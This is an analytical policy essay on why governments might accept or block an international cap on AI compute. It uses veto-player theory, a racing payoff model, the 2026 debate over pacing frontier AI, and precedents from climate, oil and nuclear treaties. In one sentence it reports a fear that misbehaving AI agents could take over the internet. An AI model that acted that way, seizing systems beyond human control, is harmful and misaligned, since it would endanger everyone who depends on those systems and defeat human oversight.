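Tsebelis's theory of veto players helps to show whose consent matters most. In this theory, the *winset* is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Suppose governments with vetoes are deciding what share of the world's compute to switch off, and each prefers policies closer to its ideal share. If the United States would like to switch off 10%, it will accept any cut below 20%, because a 20% cut is as far from its ideal as no cut. If China would like 40%, it will accept any cut below 80%. The winset for the two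 countries therefore contains only cuts below 20%, a limit set by American preferences.

If 50 more states join and all prefer a 30% cut, the range stays the same, because each would accept any cut that the United States accepts. But if a single state that wants no cut also has a veto, no agreement is possible. When a treaty needs everyone's consent, the most reluctant member therefore limits how strong it can be, and that member is not necessarily the one with the most chips.

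A leading power's ability to block reductions also depends on what happens under the treaty when governments disagree. If each reduction needs approval from both the United States and China, either can stop it by doing nothing, but if the cap falls on schedule unless both agree to stop it, neither can stop it alone. The Montreal Protocol used a rule of the second type for its planned halving of CFC production. A leading power could still leave such a treaty, but it would have to do so openly.

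### Money, the lead and the danger

A government's reasons for accepting or refusing a cap can be written as a comparison. It should accept if:

Danger avoided + payments received > money lost + value of the lead given up

A payment can cover the cost of idle chips, but it does much less to make up for losing a lead over a rival. If the United States accepted $100 billion to let China draw level, it would still face an equally strong rival.

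American policy already treats a lead in AI as valuable in itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) will gain a lasting strategic advantage. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in leading AI models and argues that democracies should avoid wasting their advantage in it.

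A government that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to accept even a small loss, and one that thinks its rival will cheat will expect a cap to avert less of the danger. Either government would refuse a cap, and an observer could easily mistake its refusal for an attempt to protect its data centres.

### The debate over pacing, September to December 2026

No government has yet had to vote on a compute cap. The nearest test is the argument in late 2026 over whether to slow AI development. That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards (quoted in *Pacing consensus*,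 Sloan 2026).

The dispute became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay with a three-step plan. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months.

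The plan does not include a compute cap. Companies would keep training models, and Amodei said they could gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that, in Amodei's view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

One critic of Plan A puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, China would catch up after 16 months, and the slowdown would have gained only eight months. Gaining the year or two that Amodei hopes for would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

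Amodei would extend the American lead by denying China advanced chips. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also proposes extending the lead, to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. But the restrictions that would let the United States slow down safely also give China a reason to distrust an invitation to join the slowdown.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still supports coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". It calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could improve itself without human control, and pace the most advanced development. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

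#### How companies and investors responded

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the first essay, and that xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, however, dismissed the risks as overblown.

Investors drew a similar line between owners and suppliers. On 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.36%, cutting its market value by $176.6 billion. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), gives falls of 5.25% for the memory manufacturer Micron and 7.25% for ASML, while the Nasdaq share index fell by only 0.56%. But shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) explains that investors were separating companies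 that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

The leaders of Google and Microsoft were sympathetic and the companies' shareholders gained, though both companies should have been among the strongest opponents if ownership of chips determined who resisted. A slower race would let the big cloud companies spend less on new chips and still earn money from the ones they have, but chip suppliers would lose future orders.

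This is weak evidence about a real cap, because pacing, unlike a falling stock cap, would leave existing chips running. The companies may also have had other motives. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked for a slowdown.

#### Washington's reasons

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the first essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for some safety measures but thought that losing America's lead would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat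 in the House, wanted quick action to slow development.

Trump also argued that the danger wasn't real. Garekar reports that he called the warnings a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He brought up money mainly as a reason to doubt the companies' sincerity.

The investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, has given both economic and political reasons. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the company might need a government loan guarantee. Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* reports that Sacks responded that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and said "We can't afford to go backwards". He later said that he still opposed bailing out individual companies. In September 2026 he accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back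 newer competitors, and said that companies worried about their models could slow down without anyone's permission.

The officials who rejected a slowdown in September talked more about rivalry than about lost investment. That doesn't prove rivalry mattered more to them, because national security is easier to defend in public than the share price of a few rich companies, and nobody had asked them to switch off a data centre. But in June the same administration had banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks over cybersecurity fears, so it was willing to impose costs on a leading company when it saw a danger.

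The White House took some smaller steps. Trump and Xi Jinping met later in September, and the American government announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

#### Beijing's reply

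China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the international governance of AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the state-run *Global Times* called the CEO's essay a Cold War playbook. But the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

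Most Chinese objections concerned the terms of a slowdown. The ministry's spokesman called for "open and inclusive development" in a statement carried by Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lizzi C. Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety but denied it the most advanced computing.

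China was also building support elsewhere. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, at a summit of large developing countries in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI network led by China. Hsiao adds that Amodei had conceded that the United States and China might never achieve a limit that each could verify. An American president could therefore reject a cap, or postpone it indefinitely, without mentioning what the cap would cost.

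### Does the trailing state want a deal more?

One of Plan A's authors argued in an online exchange that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the party ahead. If a small gap in AI could become a decisive military advantage, the trailing state would have the most to fear from continuing the race. The author accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but noted that the United States would then have more reason to.

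The critic doubted that China saw itself as losing. China leads the United States in areas such as batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity production, and it might not believe that a lead of a few months in AI models would be decisive. The critic added that if China's economy depended less on chips than that of the United States, it could gain by triggering Plan A's mutual destruction of compute. An American government that foresaw this might refuse the arrangement.

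The terms of the cap matter too. Under a cap based on current holdings, the leader keeps its advantage and no longer has to worry about being overtaken, so it may want the deal more than the follower does. A simple model shows when each argument holds. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs each state 100. A cap prevents the catastrophe and divides the 100 points between the two states. The value of racing is:

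(1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning × 100 − risk of catastrophe × 100

If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the risk is 10%, racing is worth 62 points to the leader and 8 to the follower. An equal ceiling gives each state 50 points, and a cap based on holdings gives the leader 80 and the follower 20. The table shows what each state would gain or lose by accepting each cap instead of racing.

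| What the states expect | Equal ceiling: leader | Equal ceiling: follower | Cap based on holdings: leader | Cap based on holdings: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the leader an 80% chance, with a 10% risk | −12 | +42 | +18 | +12 |
| Both expect an even race, with a 10% risk | +15 | +15 | +45 | −15 |
| The leader gives itself 80%, the follower expects an even race, and both see a 10% risk | −12 | +15 | +18 | −15 |
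| As in the first row, but the leader sees no risk | −30 | +42 | 0 | +12 |

If both states expect the leader to stay ahead, the follower wants an equal ceiling and the leader refuses it, as Plan A would predict. In that case, a cap based on holdings suits both. But if the follower expects to catch up, it rejects that cap because it would freeze a disadvantage it considers temporary.

The third row is the most worrying, because each state rates its own chances higher than its rival does, and neither cap satisfies both. A compromise that gave the leader 64 points and the follower 36 would leave each slightly better off than racing. If both thought the risk was only 5%, the leader would demand at least 71 points and the follower at least 42.5, so no division of the 100 points would satisfy both. Stronger evidence of danger could therefore do more than compensation for chips to make agreement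 possible.

Trump's public position resembles the fourth row. A leading power that sees no risk gains nothing from a cap, even one that fully preserves its advantage, so any cost to its companies would turn it against the deal. China's complaints about containment are closer to the third row.

The model leaves out cheating and the cost of idle chips. It also assumes that states can divide and exchange a strategic advantage. In the model, the follower in the first row could transfer 20 points to the leader in return for an equal ceiling, and both would gain. In practice, the leader would be taking money from the state it feared, and could not use that money to regain its position if that state later broke the agreement.

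Leading countries have sometimes pushed for limits themselves. The United States led the 1921 naval negotiations while building ships that Congress might never have paid to finish, and it pressed for cuts in CFCs when it expected to benefit even if it acted alone.

### Oil exporters and the demand for compensation

Oil exporters have a longer record of asking for payment for losses they expect from an environmental agreement. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 requires its members to consider how developing countries are affected by "response measures", meaning other countries' efforts to cut emissions. It mentions funding and insurance, and lists states that depend heavily on fossil fuel income among those that need attention. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to try to limit such harm. Negotiators have since set up a forum and an expert committee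 on the subject, but no compensation fund.

Saudi Arabia made the demand most persistently. Before the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, it asked other producers to support the idea that rich countries that cut their oil use should pay exporters. The International Energy Agency, which advises mainly oil-importing countries, calculated that even under strict climate policies, members of the oil producers' group OPEC would earn about $23 trillion between 2008 and 2030, roughly four times what they had earned over the previous 23 years. The exporters were therefore asking to be compensated for slower growth in their income. Owners of compute could make the same kind of claim if a cap slowed the growth of their profits without reducing them.

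*Striving for No* (2008), by the political scientist Joanna Depledge, describes Saudi Arabia as an obstructive negotiator that linked its demand for compensation to aid for countries threatened by climate change. Progress on one could then depend on progress on the other. If Saudi Arabia had wanted only money, it would have had a reason to help reach a deal that included payment. Its obstruction suggests that it also valued delay, because each year without strong limits was another year of oil sales.

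The negotiating rules made delay easier. Members of the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule for major decisions, partly because oil exporters opposed majority voting, so they decide by consensus. A chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector, as one did with Bolivia at Cancún in 2010, but a group of determined states can usually keep a proposal out of the text. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries supported a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the main decision did not mention fossil fuels.

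#### Who loses from stranded fuel

The states that obstruct most do not always have the most to lose. *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets* (Mercure et al., 2018) modelled a fall in demand for fossil fuels and estimated a worldwide loss of $1–4 trillion. Importers such as China and the European Union would gain, while the fossil fuel industries of Russia, the United States and Canada could nearly shut down. Some OPEC countries would be better placed because their oil is cheap to produce, so they could keep selling after others had closed their wells.

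*Reframing incentives for climate policy action* (Mercure et al., 2021) later reached a similar conclusion about strategy. Importers do best by cutting their use of fossil fuels, while low-cost exporters do best by flooding the market while demand lasts. High-cost exporters suffer whether or not they support climate policy. Saudi Arabia's obstruction therefore probably has more to do with its economy's dependence on oil than with how much of its oil would become worthless.

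Financial losses fall in different places again. In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), Semieniuk and colleagues traced 43,439 oil and gas production sites through a network of 1.8 million companies to their final owners. They estimated over $1 trillion in lost future profits. Most of the loss would fall on private investors, overwhelmingly in rich countries and partly through pension funds. A payment to the government of an oil-producing state would not reach many of these investors.

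Compute is more concentrated than oil, and most of the chips and the companies that own them are American. The government with the most power to block a cap would therefore also hear objections from most of the owners. But the American economy has many other sources of income, so the United States depends much less on compute than Saudi Arabia does on oil.

#### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

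In 2007 Ecuador tried to get paid directly for not drilling. President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under part of Yasuní National Park, a region of Amazon rainforest with extraordinary wildlife and Indigenous groups who avoid outside contact. In return, he asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. That came to a little over $4 a barrel, or about $9 per tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air.

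A trust fund run by the United Nations Development Programme opened in 2010. Contributors would receive certificates that Ecuador promised to repay if it drilled. By August 2013 the fund had collected only about $13 million, less than 0.5% of its target, though donors had pledged more. President Correa cancelled the scheme, blaming the rest of the world, and drilling began in 2016.

Potential donors had several reasons to hesitate. Correa had threatened to drill even while asking for money, and a later president could have broken the promise. Germany supported the plan early on, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute directly to the fund because he did not want to set a precedent of paying countries to do nothing. Success might have encouraged other oil producers to make similar offers. Donors would also have paid for a benefit that every country shared, so each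 had a reason to wait for the others.

In 2023 about 59% of Ecuadorian voters voted to stop drilling in the area, without any offer of payment. The government has been slow to close the wells, but the vote shows that opposition to leaving an asset unused can weaken for reasons other than money.

An international fund for chips would face some of the same problems. Donors would need to trust the United States to keep its chips off after receiving the money, and a promise of repayment would protect them little if the United States had already used the chips to gain a decisive lead. They would also be paying a much richer country than Ecuador.

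### Other possible blockers

States that make chips could obstruct a cap even though they own few chips themselves. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all have companies that are very hard to replace, and the fall in ASML's shares suggests how badly a long slowdown might hurt those companies. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that states outside a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would find it very hard to produce the most advanced chips. Because production is so concentrated, each supplier state inside the coalition has bargaining power. But the United States and China are these states' most important customers, so a supplier that refused a joint American and Chinese proposal would have few buyers left.

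Gulf governments have money but don't control the technology. In 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi planned to use five gigawatts, enough to run about five million 1,000-watt chips, not counting cooling. The investors could lose heavily under a cap, but the campus depends on American chips and export licences. The Gulf states so have a motive to resist a cap but limited power to do so while the United States supports it. Their position would be stronger if the chips had already arrived.

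The United States Senate has a much clearer veto. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always stop one. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind the United States without setting limits for developing countries in the same period. Senators could support it because they feared the cost, helping China and other competitors, or both. The president never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate.

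A president could try to bypass the Senate with an agreement that isn't a treaty, but would probably still need laws to enforce a cap and money to compensate owners. Voters may be less of an obstacle. An AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Even so, voters might not accept the financial losses of a strict cap.

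Companies and lenders have no formal veto, but they can influence governments that do. Their influence may grow as the economy comes to depend on their spending. Storm cites a Barclays estimate that AI investment could exceed 10% of American economic output by 2029. A government that feared a recession might then oppose a cap even if shareholders were fully compensated, because construction workers, chip suppliers and local governments would still lose income.

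Trailing states could reject a limit that freezes their position. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. This baseline included China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, but excluded India. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory, tested a device in 1974 and has never joined. A compute baseline could provoke the same reaction from any state that expected to build much more computing capacity later.

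Smaller states might stay out for other reasons. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that monitoring would cost a lot relative to the size of their economies, and that companies in states outside the agreement would lobby their governments not to join. It suggests offering members access to supervised compute and banning imports of AI services from countries that stay outside. These inducements may persuade a state with few chips, but the United States is unlikely to accept a cap on its own compute in return for access to supervised compute.

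### Evidence that would separate the motives

Changes in a government's position in response to different offers would be better evidence of why it refuses a cap than its public statements, which cannot settle the question. This evidence would be especially useful if only one part of the offer changed at a time.

| Main reason for refusing | What should change the government's position | What should make little difference |
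|---|---|---|
| Cost to owners | Full compensation, or an exemption for existing chips | A matching limit on the rival |
| Fear of losing the lead | A matching limit on the rival, or a cap that preserves the ratio between them | Compensation for owners |
| Disbelief in the danger | A serious accident or convincing new research | Better inspection |
| Doubt that the rival would comply | Inspectors' access to the rival's data centres, or better monitoring | Compensation for owners |

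Differences between companies would also help show whether money or rivalry drives resistance. If it is money, companies that have borrowed to buy new chips should lobby hardest against a stock cap, and those whose chips are nearly worn out should lobby least. The government's position should depend on the gap with China, and change little with the age of American chips, if rivalry is its main motive.

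Governments' past choices provide some evidence. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H20 and H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue or a tariff, which suggests that preserving the US lead did not always come first. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the choice may have been partly strategic. China gave up compute when it restricted imports of H200s, so money alone probably would not persuade it to accept a cap that left it dependent on a rival.

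The American debate of late 2026 suggests that resistance to limits came more from rivalry and disbelief in the danger than from fear of stranded chips. But nobody in that debate had proposed stranding chips, so opposition from their owners could be much stronger once a government did. The most useful test would be a firm Chinese offer to accept equal inspection and a matching limit. If the United States still refused, fear of falling behind would be a much less convincing explanation, and offering to compensate owners would then test how much the money mattered.
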